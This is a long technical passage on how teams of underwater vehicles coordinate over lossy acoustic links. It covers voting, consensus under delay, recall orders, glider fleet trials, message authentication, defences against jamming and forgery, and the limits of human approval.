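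An excluded vehicle may still be working, and may have excluded the others. A majority rule prevents the two sides from making different decisions. In the example team, a decision would need votes from three of the four vehicles, and each vehicle could vote only once. Any two groups of three share at least two vehicles, so two conflicting decisions cannot both pass. The software has to count the majority out of the original four vehicles, because if each group counted only the vehicles it could still hear, both could reach a majority.

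The drawback is that a split can prevent every vehicle from proceeding. If a layer of water separates vehicles 1 and 2 from vehicles 3 and 4, neither pair has the three votes it needs. If the relay were a fifth voter, three votes would still be enough, so the pair that could reach the relay could proceed.

Lost packets also slow voting. As with bids in an auction, vehicle 1 gets a given teammate's answer to a proposal only one time in four. The chance of getting at least two votes from three teammates in one cycle is about 16%. After a successful vote, vehicle 1 still has to tell the others the result, so it faces the two generals problem again. A majority rule prevents contradictory decisions, but it cannot ensure that every vehicle acts on the team's decision.

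Fischer and colleagues describe a majority procedure that always finishes if more than half of the participants are working at the start and none stops during the procedure. Each participant waits until it and those it has heard from form a majority, then broadcasts its vote and a list of those it heard from. These lists identify a single core group, whose votes determine the decision. The procedure also needs every message to arrive, so a lossy acoustic network would have to repeat each packet until it arrives.

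### Agreeing on a number

Like the median in the modem experiment described earlier, the vehicles' estimates of a target's position can come together gradually. In averaging consensus, each vehicle i keeps moving its estimate x towards those of its teammates:

dxᵢ/dt = a Σⱼ [xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ)]

Here τ is the delay, and the gain a sets how quickly the vehicle corrects a difference. If a is too large, the vehicle keeps correcting a difference that has already disappeared, and overshoots. For a fixed network with two-way links and the same delay on each, Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, gave the condition for reaching the average:

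τ < π / (2λmax)

λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the sum of one vehicle's link gains, and each other entry is minus the gain between two vehicles, or zero if they have no link. For four vehicles that all exchange estimates, the diagonal entries are 3a and the others are −a. The eigenvalues are 0, 4a, 4a and 4a, so λmax is 4a.

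The limit comes from the equation for the disagreement e between the vehicles, de/dt = −λe(t − τ). At the limit, e oscillates as cos(λt) with constant amplitude. This satisfies the equation when the delay τ is a quarter of the oscillation's period, or λτ = π/2.

With a delay of 100 seconds, 4a must be below π/200, so the gain a must be below 0.0039 per second. At a = 0.002, λτ is 0.8, and the vehicles' estimates converge. At a = 0.005, λτ is 2, and the estimates swing increasingly far apart. Without delay, the estimates would converge at both gains.

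The example team's packets arrive 100 seconds apart on average, but the newest report may be a few seconds or several minutes old, so using the average in the formula gives no guarantee. Software that keeps moving towards the same old report during a long gap can overshoot badly. Making one correction per packet is safer, for instance by moving halfway to the received estimate. The new value then lies between the vehicle's own estimate and the received one, so the team's estimates never leave the range in which they started.

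Random packet loss can still shift the value the vehicles agree on. Suppose vehicle 1 places a stationary target at 0 metres on an east–west line and vehicle 2 places it at 400. If both packets arrive, both vehicles change their estimates to the average, 200. If only vehicle 1 receives a packet, the estimates become 200 and 400, and a successful exchange in the next cycle brings both to 300 instead of the original average. If the target is moving, the vehicles also have to project their estimates to the same time before averaging them, as they do when comparing tracks.

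Other proofs cover random loss. *Convergence Time Distributions for Max-Consensus over Unreliable Networks* (2026) cites a proof for max-consensus, in which each participant adopts the highest value received. Despite random link failures, the participants agree with probability one if the network is well enough connected on average. In *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, Fraigniaud and colleagues found rules for participants that must stop after a fixed number of rounds. The rules minimize the expected gap between the participants' final numbers, and were proved optimal for two participants.

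### A recall order

Suppose the supervisor wants all four vehicles back. The relay sends the recall order at the start of every cycle, and each vehicle that has received it sets an acknowledgement bit in its own packets.

| | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| All four vehicles have received the order | 88% | 99.6% |
| The relay has all four acknowledgements | 63% | 97.7% |

After five cycles, there is a 25% chance that every vehicle has the order but the supervisor cannot yet tell. If one vehicle's acknowledgement is still missing after ten cycles, there is a one in six chance that the vehicle has not received the order. Otherwise, only its acknowledgements have failed to get through. These figures again assume independent losses, and a bad link would make it more likely that the vehicle is still on its mission.

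A recall does not require the vehicles to act together, so each can turn back as soon as it receives the order. The supervisor can also act safely on the acknowledgements, for example by keeping a ship out of the area until all four acknowledgements have arrived and the vehicles have had time to leave. The ship may have to wait indefinitely, but the supervisor will not send it in on a false assumption about who received the order.

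The vehicles themselves know less. Vehicle 2 may have all the packets it needs to return and still not know whether vehicle 3 is coming too, or whether vehicle 3 is relying on it to finish a lane. Acknowledgements between the vehicles would help, but *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates a theorem that delivery of a message can never become common knowledge over a lossy link.

If the supervisor cancels the recall, some vehicles may receive only the recall and others only the cancellation. Numbering the orders partly solves this problem. Each vehicle follows and relays the highest-numbered order it has received, which is a form of max-consensus. However, vehicles that have not yet received the newest order still follow an old one.

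A vehicle that misses the recall travels another 75 metres each cycle under a permission the supervisor has withdrawn. Repeating the recall makes a long overrun unlikely but sets no upper limit on the distance. To guarantee a limit, the vehicle needs a rule that does not depend on receiving packets, such as an approval that expires at a time set before the dive.

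## Glider fleets in ocean science and what they show about coordination

Some ocean scientists already give their vehicles plans that expire. *Multi-AUV Control and Adaptive Sampling in Monterey Bay* (Fiorelli, Leonard and colleagues, 2006) describes underwater gliders off California that followed plans with waypoints, depth limits and a maximum duration. The gliders surfaced every two hours for a satellite fix and a new plan. Glider fleets have since worked this way for weeks at a time, much longer than most of the acoustic trials described so far.

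### How a glider moves and reports

A glider has no propeller. It makes itself slightly heavier than the water to sink and slightly lighter to rise, and its fixed wings turn part of this vertical motion into forward motion, so it follows a sawtooth path. The gliders in *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet* (Leonard, Paley and colleagues, 2010) were about 2 metres long, weighed 50 kilograms and moved forward at 0.3 to 0.5 m/s. At such low speeds they use little energy, so they can operate for weeks to months.

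A glider navigates underwater by dead reckoning, with an error of 10% to 20% of the distance travelled. At the surface it gets a satellite fix, sends its measurements and status by satellite telephone, and receives new instructions. The difference between the fix and the dead-reckoned position also gives an estimate of the current. If a glider surfaces 1,080 metres north of its dead-reckoned position after three hours, the water has carried it north at an average of about 0.1 m/s.

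### Where the next measurement helps most

In adaptive sampling, scientists send vehicles to the places where new measurements should most reduce their uncertainty about the ocean, and change the plan as conditions change. This applies value of information to positions instead of messages.

To score a sampling plan, Leonard and colleagues first estimated from earlier glider data how similar the water is at two points a distance d and a time t apart:

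C = e^(−d/22 km − t/2.2 days)

C is 1 for the same place and time and falls towards 0 as the points get further apart in space or time. If the instruments are perfect, one measurement leaves a fraction 1 − C² of the original variance at the other point. C is 0.71 for a temperature reading taken 5 km away six hours ago, so about half of the variance remains. If the reading were a day and a half old instead, 84% would remain. A second glider beside the first would not reduce the variance further.

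The score for the whole fleet is

I = −log E

where E is the remaining share of the variance, averaged over the area and taking all the measurements into account. A higher score means less uncertainty.

The score depends only on where and when the gliders measure, so a computer can calculate it for a planned route before any glider follows it. For the same reason, it can't show whether the resulting ocean forecast is correct. It also assumes that the water varies over the same distances and times everywhere in the area.

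### Triangles in Monterey Bay, 2003

In August 2003, Fiorelli and colleagues had three gliders hold a triangular formation in two trials. A computer on shore simulated forces that pushed two gliders apart when they were too close and pulled them together when they were too far apart. The triangle formed around a virtual leader, a moving point in the software that slowed down when the gliders fell out of formation.

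The first trial lasted 16 hours. The gliders were supposed to stay 3 km apart, and the average error was 423 metres. In the second trial, the current exceeded 0.3 m/s several times, while the gliders' own speed was about 0.4 m/s. The planned spacing was again 3 km in the later part of that trial, and the average error was 651 metres.

The gliders could not communicate underwater, and the computer always worked with old information. To keep each glider's time at the surface short, the computer prepared the next plan before the glider came up, using positions from the previous surfacing. Its estimate of the ocean current was even older.

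For the rest of the 2003 experiment, the gliders followed fixed tracks without coordination. Strong currents pushed the gliders together, and the sampling score fell. This led the researchers to try coordinating a larger fleet for longer.

### Six gliders for 24 days, 2006

In August 2006, ten gliders sampled a 22 by 40 km area just northwest of Monterey Bay. Four patrolled the edges, and the other six covered the interior on closed loops, normally two to a loop. Software coordinated these six for 24 days.

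The spacing rule set each glider's course from the positions and directions of its neighbours, not from a fixed timetable. If a current slowed one glider, that glider cut inside the loop to catch up, and the other glider on the loop swung outside to avoid overtaking it. The rule had no leader, so no single glider's failure could stop the rest.

Two gliders on the same loop were supposed to stay half a loop apart. Their spacing error was 0% when they were perfectly spaced and 100% when they were at the same point. One loop had a perimeter of 71 km, so the ideal spacing was 35.5 km and a 10% error was about 3.6 km.

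The gliders did not calculate any of this themselves. A computer at Princeton University ran the rule for all six, and a server at Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution passed the results on. Each glider surfaced about every three hours, at a different time from the others. Whenever one came up, the software

1. used the currents reported by the gliders to predict where and when each would next surface,
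2. ran the spacing rule forward from those predicted positions, and
3. turned the resulting paths into waypoints, which each glider collected at the surface.

About 80% of the predicted surfacing positions were within 1.6 km of the actual positions, but 10% were more than 2 km off. The Engineer reported in *Robot school takes to sea* that the algorithms allowed the gliders to make decisions independently. The gliders operated without people for days at a time, but they still depended on the computer on shore. When an interruption in satellite communication halted one glider, its spacing error rose sharply and fell only later.

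#### Currents and human decisions

About one current measurement in ten exceeded 0.32 m/s, the glider speed assumed in the software. A glider heading into such a current makes no progress, regardless of the spacing rule. In early August, five gliders followed their loops well for three days, mostly within 2 km of the track and with spacing errors below 40%. Then a strengthening northward current nearly stopped four of them.

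The researchers responded by reversing the direction of travel, so that the gliders would go north near the shore, where the current was strongest, and return south in deeper water. One pair recovered its spacing, but the other did so only after the team briefly sent its two gliders around the loop in opposite directions. The sampling score fell and recovered along with the spacing. No uncoordinated fleet was in the same water for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the new patterns and how much from changes in the current.

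Over the 24 days, the team used 14 patterns, which lasted from less than a day to 4.1 days. It made some changes because of currents, and others because of leaks, a broken rudder or the arrival of another glider. Scientists also asked for more measurements over the head of an underwater canyon, where they suspected that cold water was rising. They discussed and voted on such changes through a website, which let them stay at their own institutions. They could also simulate a pattern beforehand in currents from three ocean forecasts. Before the last change, two forecasts indicated that a glider near a strong southward current would stay on its track, and it did.

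The forecasts were less useful for the four gliders on the edges. These gliders had little room to avoid currents, and the ocean models did not predict the currents that mattered most. An experienced pilot therefore decided when each glider should turn around. A strong current still pushed some of them out of the area, and the team found no solution until the current weakened.

The supervisors' information was often hours old, while vehicles in the example team had information about each other that was 75 seconds old on average. Yet the gliders' decisions stayed close to what the supervisors had approved, because people chose the pattern and the waypoints were set on shore before any glider received them. The gliders strayed mostly because the water moved them, and the researchers could measure how far at the next surfacing.

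### Following a drifting layer of microbes, 2018

A vehicle that has to stay submerged for days needs a different arrangement. In *A system of coordinated autonomous robots for Lagrangian studies of microbes*, Zhang, Ryan and colleagues (2021) followed a layer of microscopic life about 100 metres down in an eddy north of Hawaii. The layer drifted with the current and could rise or sink by 36 metres in four hours.

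The researchers used two propeller-driven underwater vehicles, Aku and Opah, and a surface craft, Mola. Aku first dived through the layer and recorded the temperature where chlorophyll was highest. It then adjusted its depth to stay at that temperature and circled with a radius of about 10 metres to drift with the water. It was within 0.15°C of the target 98.4% of the time and collected 64 samples from the layer during two deployments, each including several days without surfacing.

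Opah tracked Aku by sound and spiralled up and down around it to measure the surrounding water. Mola also tracked Aku by sound and relayed Aku's position to a ship by satellite, so the scientists could follow Aku in real time and intervene if necessary, even though it never surfaced during the sampling.

For about the first day and a half, Opah could not track Aku steadily, and the distance between them grew. At one point, Opah's measurements made it look as though Aku had left the layer, but Aku's own temperature readings showed that it was still there. Opah was too far away for its measurements to represent the water around Aku. A supervisor with only Opah's data could have ordered Aku to make an unnecessary correction.

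Each vehicle controlled its own movement, but the team needed little coordination because the roles were fixed, and Aku could do its job whether or not Opah kept up. MBARI, the Monterey Bay research institute that built the system, notes that the vehicles did not share what they sensed. Its engineers were still developing that exchange, which would, for example, let Aku signal to Opah that the layer had suddenly risen, so that Opah could concentrate on that depth.

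### Glider fleets in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent public information on large glider fleets comes from REPMUS, an annual exercise with uncrewed craft off Portugal. JASCO's *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations* describes a September 2025 test in which eleven gliders from two manufacturers listened for a target, an underwater vehicle, and together located it in near real time. JASCO, which makes acoustic sensors and took part in the test, does not report position errors, how often the gliders surfaced, or where the computers combining their bearings were located. According to JASCO, three gliders located acoustic targets at the 2024 exercise, and their positions and contacts went to the exercise commander.

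Teledyne Marine (2026) announced that the British, American and German navies would operate 21 of its gliders in the 2026 exercise, for anti-submarine warfare and surveillance. Nineteen were standard Slocum gliders, the type that made up the coordinated group of six in 2006, and two were a model called Sentinel. Marine Technology News' *Teledyne Marine Demonstrates UUV Capabilities at REPMUS 2026* (2026) still described the gliders' work as "expected" on 17 September, about a week before the exercise ended. Neither account includes detection rates or explains how the navies coordinated the fleet. The announcement shows that navies are willing to deploy many gliders together, but it is not evidence that the gliders made joint decisions.

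*Royal Navy trials new ASW sensing package* (Willett, 2026) shows more clearly where processing happens in a related system at the same exercise. Uncrewed aircraft and boats received radio signals from sonobuoys, which are floating sonar sensors, and computers on shore processed the sound. The Royal Navy planned to move this processing onto the craft within a year. That would reduce delays and the amount of data to send, but people on shore would then receive conclusions instead of the underlying sound.

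Other tests have had submerged vehicles do more together. According to the European Defence Agency (2026), a European project that ended in February 2026 tested formation control and data exchange in mixed swarms, including at REPMUS 2025. Riviera reports that an uncrewed boat launched and commanded a glider in a British naval demonstration, but a company controlled the boat remotely.

Scientists also continue to combine data from several vehicles after a mission. Herrera, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-AUV Marine Life Tracking with Single Hydrophone Payloads*, located an acoustic tag of the kind used on sharks to within about 10 metres in short ocean trials. Each vehicle carried one hydrophone and measured changes in its distance to the tag. The researchers combined these measurements offline and needed to know the starting distance.

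### Which trials were decentralized

| Trial | Where the coordination ran | Contact with people | Data exchanged between vehicles underwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Bay 2003, three gliders | One computer on shore | Every 2 hours | None |
| Monterey Bay 2006, six gliders | One computer on shore | About every 3 hours | None |
| Hawaii 2018, two underwater vehicles and a surface craft | On each vehicle | Through the surface craft while Aku was submerged | Acoustic tracking signals, but no measurements of the water |
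| REPMUS 2025, eleven gliders | Not published | Near real time | Not published |

Both Monterey Bay experiments therefore show central planning with infrequent contact. The 2006 results also support the spacing rule, which worked without a leader and with three to six gliders. But a single computer applied the rule using one set of data, so the gliders never had to act on different information about each other. They also sent no acoustic packets, so packet loss could not affect them.

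Leonard and colleagues chose this design because software on the gliders would have needed extensive sea trials, and because gliders so far apart had few ways to sense each other. Zhang and colleagues put the usual range of commercial acoustic modems at several kilometres. Two gliders on opposite sides of a 71 km loop would usually be out of range, so the spacing that helps them sample well also makes direct coordination hard.

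The Hawaiian study is better evidence for decentralized coordination because the vehicles stayed together without instructions from shore, but it tested only following. None of the trials with published measurements required submerged vehicles to divide tasks, agree on a target or resolve conflicting information.

### What carries over to military teams

The gliders' endurance is as useful to a navy listening for submarines for months as it is to an oceanographer, but their low speed matters more to the navy. A submarine at 5 m/s travels 54 km in three hours, while a glider at 0.32 m/s travels about 3.5 km. Gliders can therefore form a listening barrier, but they can't follow a submarine that crosses it.

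Surfacing every three hours was frequent enough in 2006 because the water properties the scientists were measuring changed over days. If a glider detects a submarine at a random time between surfacings, it reports the contact an average of 90 minutes later, when the submarine may be 27 km away. A larger fleet would update the supervisor more often, about every nine minutes if 21 gliders surfaced at evenly spaced times. But each glider would still get new orders only every three hours, so a fleet that has to respond to a submarine must either surface more often or make more decisions underwater.

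Gliders sampling the ocean face currents that are hard to predict, but they do not face an opponent. A submarine commander who discovers a regular patrol pattern can wait for a gap, so a pattern that scores well for ocean sampling may be a poor barrier. An opponent can also attack the kind of satellite link that the Monterey Bay fleets relied on. REPMUS 2025 included electronic jamming and dummy mines, according to the European Defence Agency (2025), but JASCO mentions neither an evasive target nor jamming of the gliders in its account of the glider test.

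Frequent contact makes a fleet harder to conceal. A fleet of 21 gliders that each surfaced every three hours would surface 168 times a day in total, and each satellite call is a chance for an opponent to detect one. Even without an opponent, Fiorelli and colleagues considered it dangerous for gliders to wait for each other at the surface, because of wind and fishing boats. A relay like Mola lets the vehicle below stay submerged, but the relay's position and the acoustic signals can still reveal the vehicle. A covert team would probably have to go longer without contact than any of these scientific fleets did.

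Mistakes in the scientific trials did little harm. A poor pattern in Monterey Bay spoiled a few days of measurements, and the data were less useful for a day and a half when Opah lost track of Aku. In both cases, people had time to notice the problem and try something else. The Royal Navy (2026) is investing in underwater sensors, autonomous platforms and "lethality capabilities" under a single programme, Atlantic Bastion. If a false contact from a glider contributed to an attack, the team could not correct the mistake at the next surfacing. The scientific results therefore support letting vehicles adjust their own paths within an approved pattern, but they provide little evidence on whether a team should decide what a contact is.

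Scientific and naval deployments also differ in access to the data afterwards. The Monterey Bay team had every glider's reported positions and planned waypoints on shore, so it could calculate when the spacing failed and relate the failure to the current. Aku's recorded temperatures showed whether it had left the layer. A navy can do the same analysis if it recovers its vehicles and they have kept the necessary records, but outsiders may never see the results. JASCO published a map of where the eleven gliders at REPMUS 2025 located the target on one day, but did not include the errors in those locations.

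## False messages and jamming

Unlike the gliders in Monterey Bay, a military team may face an opponent who blocks its packets, repeats old ones, forges new ones or captures a vehicle. Sound spreads in all directions, so anyone in range with a suitable modem can listen and transmit. Diamant, Casari and Tomasin wrote in *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2018) that underwater packets are rarely encrypted, which leaves these networks open to faked messages.

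| Attack | Picture it corrupts | How the team behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming (blocking packets with noise) | Every picture that depends on new packets, including the supervisor's | Vehicles rely on old positions and plans, duplicate work, and eventually follow their rules for silence |
| Replay (repeating or delaying a genuine packet) | Positions and task lists | Vehicles misjudge where they are, or leave a contact to a teammate that has given it up |
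| Forgery | Contacts, searched areas and orders | Vehicles chase a false contact or skip an area that none of them has searched |
| Capture of a member | Any shared picture | Teammates accept false reports because they come with valid keys |

Delaying a packet does harm even if its content is genuine. In one-way ranging, a 0.1-second delay adds 150 metres to the measured range, because sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle accepts this range, its position estimate can shift by about as much, and so can the positions of everything it maps or tracks.

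Forgery is especially harmful when vehicles always accept the highest value, such as when they obey the recall order with the highest number. One forged order with a very high number would make them ignore the supervisor's genuine orders.

### What a tag costs

A checksum detects accidental errors, but anyone can calculate the right checksum for a forged packet. An authentication tag is a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the packet if the result differs from the tag. A forger without the key has to guess the tag, and each guess at an n-bit tag has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right.

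The table shows what a tag displaces from the example team's 32-byte packet, which has room for a vehicle's status and four contacts.

| Tag | Share of packet | Contacts that still fit with the status | Chance of success per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | – |
| 4 bytes | 1/8 | 3 | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 8 bytes | 1/4 | 2 | about 1 in 18 billion billion |
| 16 bytes | 1/2 | 1 | about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ |

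Hamilton, Barnett and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Secure and Interoperable Underwater Acoustic Communications* that networks on land need tags of more than 96 bits. They argue that 32 or 64 bits can be enough underwater because the link carries so few messages. At 80 bits per second, each guess takes 3.2 seconds to send. A forger who transmitted continuously for a year could make about 10 million guesses and would have a 0.23% chance of matching a 32-bit tag. For the example team, it is reasonable to give up one contact per packet for this protection.

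### Keys and counters

A replayed packet has a valid tag, so each packet also needs a number that its sender never uses twice. A receiver rejects any packet whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted from that sender. Lost packets cause no problem, because the numbers only have to increase.

In sea experiments, Hamilton and colleagues sent 16 bits for this purpose, 4 for the sender and 12 for a counter. With the 32-bit tag, security took up 48 bits, or 19% of a packet the size of the example team's. A 12-bit counter can number 4,096 packets, which would last a vehicle in the team 57 hours. The team could save the 16 bits, because its status already contains the sender and the time in seconds. The software would include both in the tag calculation, along with the date, which it doesn't need to transmit.

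If the receiver missed the original packet, a counter cannot reveal that a copy was delayed, because the receiver has not seen that number before. The packet's timestamp reveals long delays, but it counts whole seconds, so a delay of a tenth of a second is too short to show up.

The vehicles load their keys before the dive. If they all share one key, a single tag serves every listener, but an opponent who captures one vehicle can then impersonate any member, including the relay. A separate key for each pair would prevent this, but a broadcast to four listeners would then need four tags, which at 4 bytes each would fill half the packet. The relay could still use separate tags for orders, which are short, and a captured vehicle then couldn't forge an order from the supervisor to its teammates.

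*Authentication of Underwater Assets* (Téglásy, Wengle and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for two devices to create a new key during a mission. Each sends the other an encrypted time stamp, and both derive the new key from the two stamps and their original key. If they delete the stamps, an opponent who later captures a device cannot work out the new key from the original one. The method worked in air, in a small tank and in a harbour on the Trondheim fjord, where two modems derived the same key. The security steps added at most 3 seconds to the exchange. The harbour test did not include an attacker.

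### What JANUS protects

JANUS, the open NATO standard that CMRE's mine-hunting vehicles use, is meant for first contact between devices from different makers. It transmits at 80 bits per second, and its basic packet has 64 bits, of which 34 are free for data. The standard protects against accidents, using an 8-bit checksum to detect damaged packets and frequency hopping to cope with echoes.

Hamilton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that JANUS had no built-in security as originally designed. *Authenticated Encryption for Underwater Communication* (Petrović, Téglásy and Katsikas, 2022) also lists no security mechanisms for JANUS. A standard JANUS packet thus doesn't prove who sent it or when, and anyone can read it. NATO issued the current version, *Digital Underwater Signalling Standard for Network Node Discovery & Interoperability*, in February 2024. Its public catalogue entry does not mention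 security, and the published assessments of JANUS's weaknesses predate this version. Designers should therefore assume that users still have to add their own protection.

Teams can encrypt a packet's data field or a longer message attached to the packet. Hamilton and colleagues sent encrypted messages of up to 60 bytes this way off Portugal in September 2021, using two buoys about a kilometre apart and a wave-powered surface craft. The trial showed that encrypted packets can be sent at sea, but it did not test how well they resist forgery. The researchers recorded the signals for later tests of attacks.

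The British add-on Venilia fits encryption into the basic packet, leaving only 8 bits for the message, enough to choose from 256 phrases agreed before the mission. A recall order fits, but a contact report in the example team's format takes 42 bits and does not. Venilia has no separate authentication tag and relies on an encrypted 5-bit checksum to detect false messages. Random bits would match the checksum one time in 32, although the two encrypted addresses would also have to make sense when decrypted.

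Phorcys, a newer British-led system, encrypts everything and makes the signal resemble noise to anyone without the key. It adds no security data to the packet. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that modems from two manufacturers used it to transmit to each other at a 2023 exercise in Jervis Bay. Work on its resistance to interference was continuing.

NATO is now trying to make such systems work together. Tringham (2026) reported in *MANGROVE Completes Phase 1 of NATO Underwater Network Plan* that an industry group had delivered an architecture of more than 600 pages, which combines existing standards and includes security principles. NATO plans to use it at sea in July 2027.

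### Checking reports against range and speed

Some checks work even if the opponent has the keys. A vehicle in the example team covers 75 metres in a 50-second cycle, so if two successive reports place it 400 metres apart, at least one is wrong. Packet loss weakens this check. After ten missed packets, the vehicle could have travelled more than 800 metres, so a false jump of 400 metres would pass.

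Any receiver can also compare reported positions with measured ranges, as the relay can do to find navigation errors. This check weakens as the receiver's own position becomes less certain, which is also when the vehicle most needs a range. For example, the 0.1-second packet delay adds 150 metres to the measured range. Suppose that the sender's position is exact and the range normally has a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the receiver's position uncertainty is 20 metres, the extra 150 metres is more than seven times the expected error (√(20² + 5²)), so the software should reject the range. After an hour of dead reckoning, the uncertainty may be 108 metres. The extra distance is then only 1.4 times the expected error, and the software accepts the range.

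Two-way exchanges can reveal a delay that one-way ranging misses. In Téglásy and colleagues' method, the first device compares the travel times out and back, which should be nearly equal. A 0.1-second delay in one direction makes them differ by that amount. The comparison cannot detect equal delays in both directions, and it requires a reply, which the example team receives only one time in four.

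One range measurement only places the sender somewhere on a circle, so receivers in several directions are better than one. Diamant and colleagues also use the echoes in a received signal, which depend on where the sender and receiver are. An attacker can usually imitate these echoes for only one receiver at a time. In their method, several trusted receivers check whether a packet's echoes fit the claimed sender, and one node combines the results. They tested it in simulations and at sea. Téglásy and colleagues point out that the method does not stop an attacker who places a modem right beside a trusted receiver. In the example team, three chosen receivers would all get a given packet only one time in eight.

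This approach is harder to use with moving vehicles because their echoes change. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) addresses this by tracking the sender's movement from features of the received signal, which requires transmitting very little extra data.

### Discarding extreme values

None of these checks detects a captured vehicle that reports its own position correctly but lies about a target. In averaging consensus, such a vehicle can dictate the final value or prevent agreement, as *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) notes.

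Suppose vehicles 1, 2 and 3 place a target 390, 400 and 410 metres east of the relay, and captured vehicle 4 reports 1,000 metres. If the honest vehicles average all four values, they get 550 metres. If they keep averaging while vehicle 4 keeps reporting 1,000, their estimates gradually converge to 1,000 metres.

A method called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) limits the damage. To tolerate one deceptive member, each vehicle

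1. discards the highest value it has received, if that is above its own,
2. discards the lowest value it has received, if that is below its own, and
3. averages the remaining values with its own.

Vehicle 1 discards 1,000 and gets 400. Vehicles 2 and 3 each discard 1,000 and 390 and get 405. All three results fall within the range of the honest starting values, and no vehicle has to identify the lying teammate.

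Discarding extreme values also removes genuine ones. If only one vehicle has detected a submarine, its report is the outlier, and the others will ignore it. The method therefore suits quantities that every vehicle can measure, such as the position of a target they are all tracking.

When packets are lost, the honest members' estimates stay within their original range but may stop converging. A vehicle that receives only one value discards it and keeps its own. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a condition that guarantees convergence. With one deceptive member, at least one of any two separate groups of members must contain a member that receives values from three or more members outside its group. Four vehicles cannot meet this condition, although in the example above they would still converge if every packet arrived. Five members, including the relay, meet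 it over perfect links.

When half of all packets are lost, the five vehicles have about a 1 in 9,400 chance of meeting the condition in a single cycle. Pooling packets from five cycles raises the chance to 91%, but some values are then four minutes old. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) takes the same approach for robots with unreliable links and calculates only the probability that the network is robust enough.

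Cutting off a suspect can also isolate honest team members. In a simulation in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), removing one deceptive member disconnected two honest ones from the rest. W-MSR failed in the same simulation because the network had too few links. The paper's own method succeeded by creating new links, which submerged vehicles can do only within range of each other.

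### Why one liar requires four members

Averaging does not help with a choice such as whether to return or continue. For such decisions, a team of n members that includes f deceptive ones can guarantee agreement among the honest members only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

When messages are unsigned, a vehicle cannot prove to others what a teammate told it. A team then needs at least four vehicles to tolerate one deceptive member, and at least seven to tolerate two.

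Three vehicles are not enough if one of them may send false messages. Suppose vehicle 1 orders vehicle 2 to return, and vehicle 3 then reports receiving an order from vehicle 1 to continue. Either vehicle 1 gave different orders or vehicle 3 is misreporting the order it received. Vehicle 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so it can use no rule to determine which teammate to trust.

With four vehicles, vehicle 1 sends an order to the other three, which repeat it to one another and follow the majority. If vehicle 1 honestly orders "return" and a captured vehicle 4 reports "continue", vehicles 2 and 3 each have two reports of "return" and one of "continue", so both return. If vehicle 1 is lying, the other three compare the same set of orders and reach the same decision.

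The four vehicles need every message. If vehicle 2 misses vehicle 3's report, it has one "return" and one "continue", as it would in a team of three. The full exchange requires nine successful receptions, and without repeats all nine succeed only once in 512 attempts. If the vehicles spend five cycles on the order and five on the reports, the chance of completing the exchange rises to 75%, but it takes about eight minutes.

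A link that stays bad is a more serious problem. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives a second condition, that the number of deceptive members must be less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Four fully linked vehicles have a connectivity of 3 by the usual convention, which is just enough to tolerate one deceptive member. If one pair loses its link, the connectivity falls to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Including the relay as a fifth member can provide a margin.

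Acoustic broadcasts make it harder for a captured vehicle to send its teammates conflicting messages, because everyone in range hears the same packet. Packet loss weakens this protection. If the captured vehicle broadcasts "return" in one cycle and "continue" in the next, there is a 28% chance that one of its three teammates receives only the first message and another receives only the second. The teammates cannot distinguish this from a genuine change of orders.

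Digital signatures would let a vehicle prove what it received, because only the sender can produce them. Tags made with a shared key do not provide this proof, since any member could have made them. However, common signatures are 64 bytes long, which would fill two of the example team's packets.

### Telling jamming from ordinary loss

*A Game-Theoretic and Experimental Analysis of Energy-Depleting Underwater Jamming Attacks* (Signori, Chiariotti and colleagues, 2019) reports jamming measurements from Lake Garda, Italy. On 17 October 2019, a transmitter sent a 64-byte packet every two seconds over 80 metres. A jammer of equal power operated 20 to 180 metres from the receiver. Without jamming, the link lost 4% of packets.

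Their channel models predicted that the jammer would have no effect beyond about 80 metres, or 40 metres with error correction. In the lake, losses remained relatively high even when the jammer was far away. The researchers attribute the difference to optimistic models that left out the echoes and noise of shallow water. A vehicle that used such a model to recognize jamming could therefore mistake losses from echoes and noise for jamming.

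A long silence is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a layer of water cuts a vehicle off for ten cycles in one mission out of 50, and an opponent does so in one mission out of 500. Then only one in 11 such silences is due to jamming. Louder background noise at the receiver is a further clue to jamming, because a layer of water does not cause it. But passing ships do, and the Lake Garda receiver was near a busy ferry station and a boat rental. The vehicle can store its noise readings and any packets it rejected, which may later help investigators find evidence of tampering.

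### When silence triggers an action

Several rules in the earlier examples take effect when expected messages don't arrive. A claim to a contact lapses after ten cycles, a team stops waiting for a missing vote, and a vehicle returns to a safe point when its abort timer runs out. An opponent who blocks packets for long enough can trigger all of these rules without forging a message or knowing a key.

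Signori and colleagues modelled a similar weakness mathematically. Their transmitter responds to losses by sending up to twice as many packets, so a jammer can drain the battery by causing losses. A battery that lasts for 50 blocks of data without extra packets lasts for only 25 if the transmitter always sends the maximum. In the example team, repeating every lost message would use up time slots that the vehicles need for new information.

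The team still needs defaults for cases such as a missed recall, but designers should choose each one assuming that an opponent will trigger it. If vehicles surface after 30 minutes of silence, jamming can bring them up where an opponent can see them. If they take over a silent teammate's search area, jamming can draw them out of their own lanes. If they stop searching and wait at an agreed depth and place, jamming can still end the search, but it cannot make them do anything the supervisor has not approved.

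## Leaders, peers and human approval

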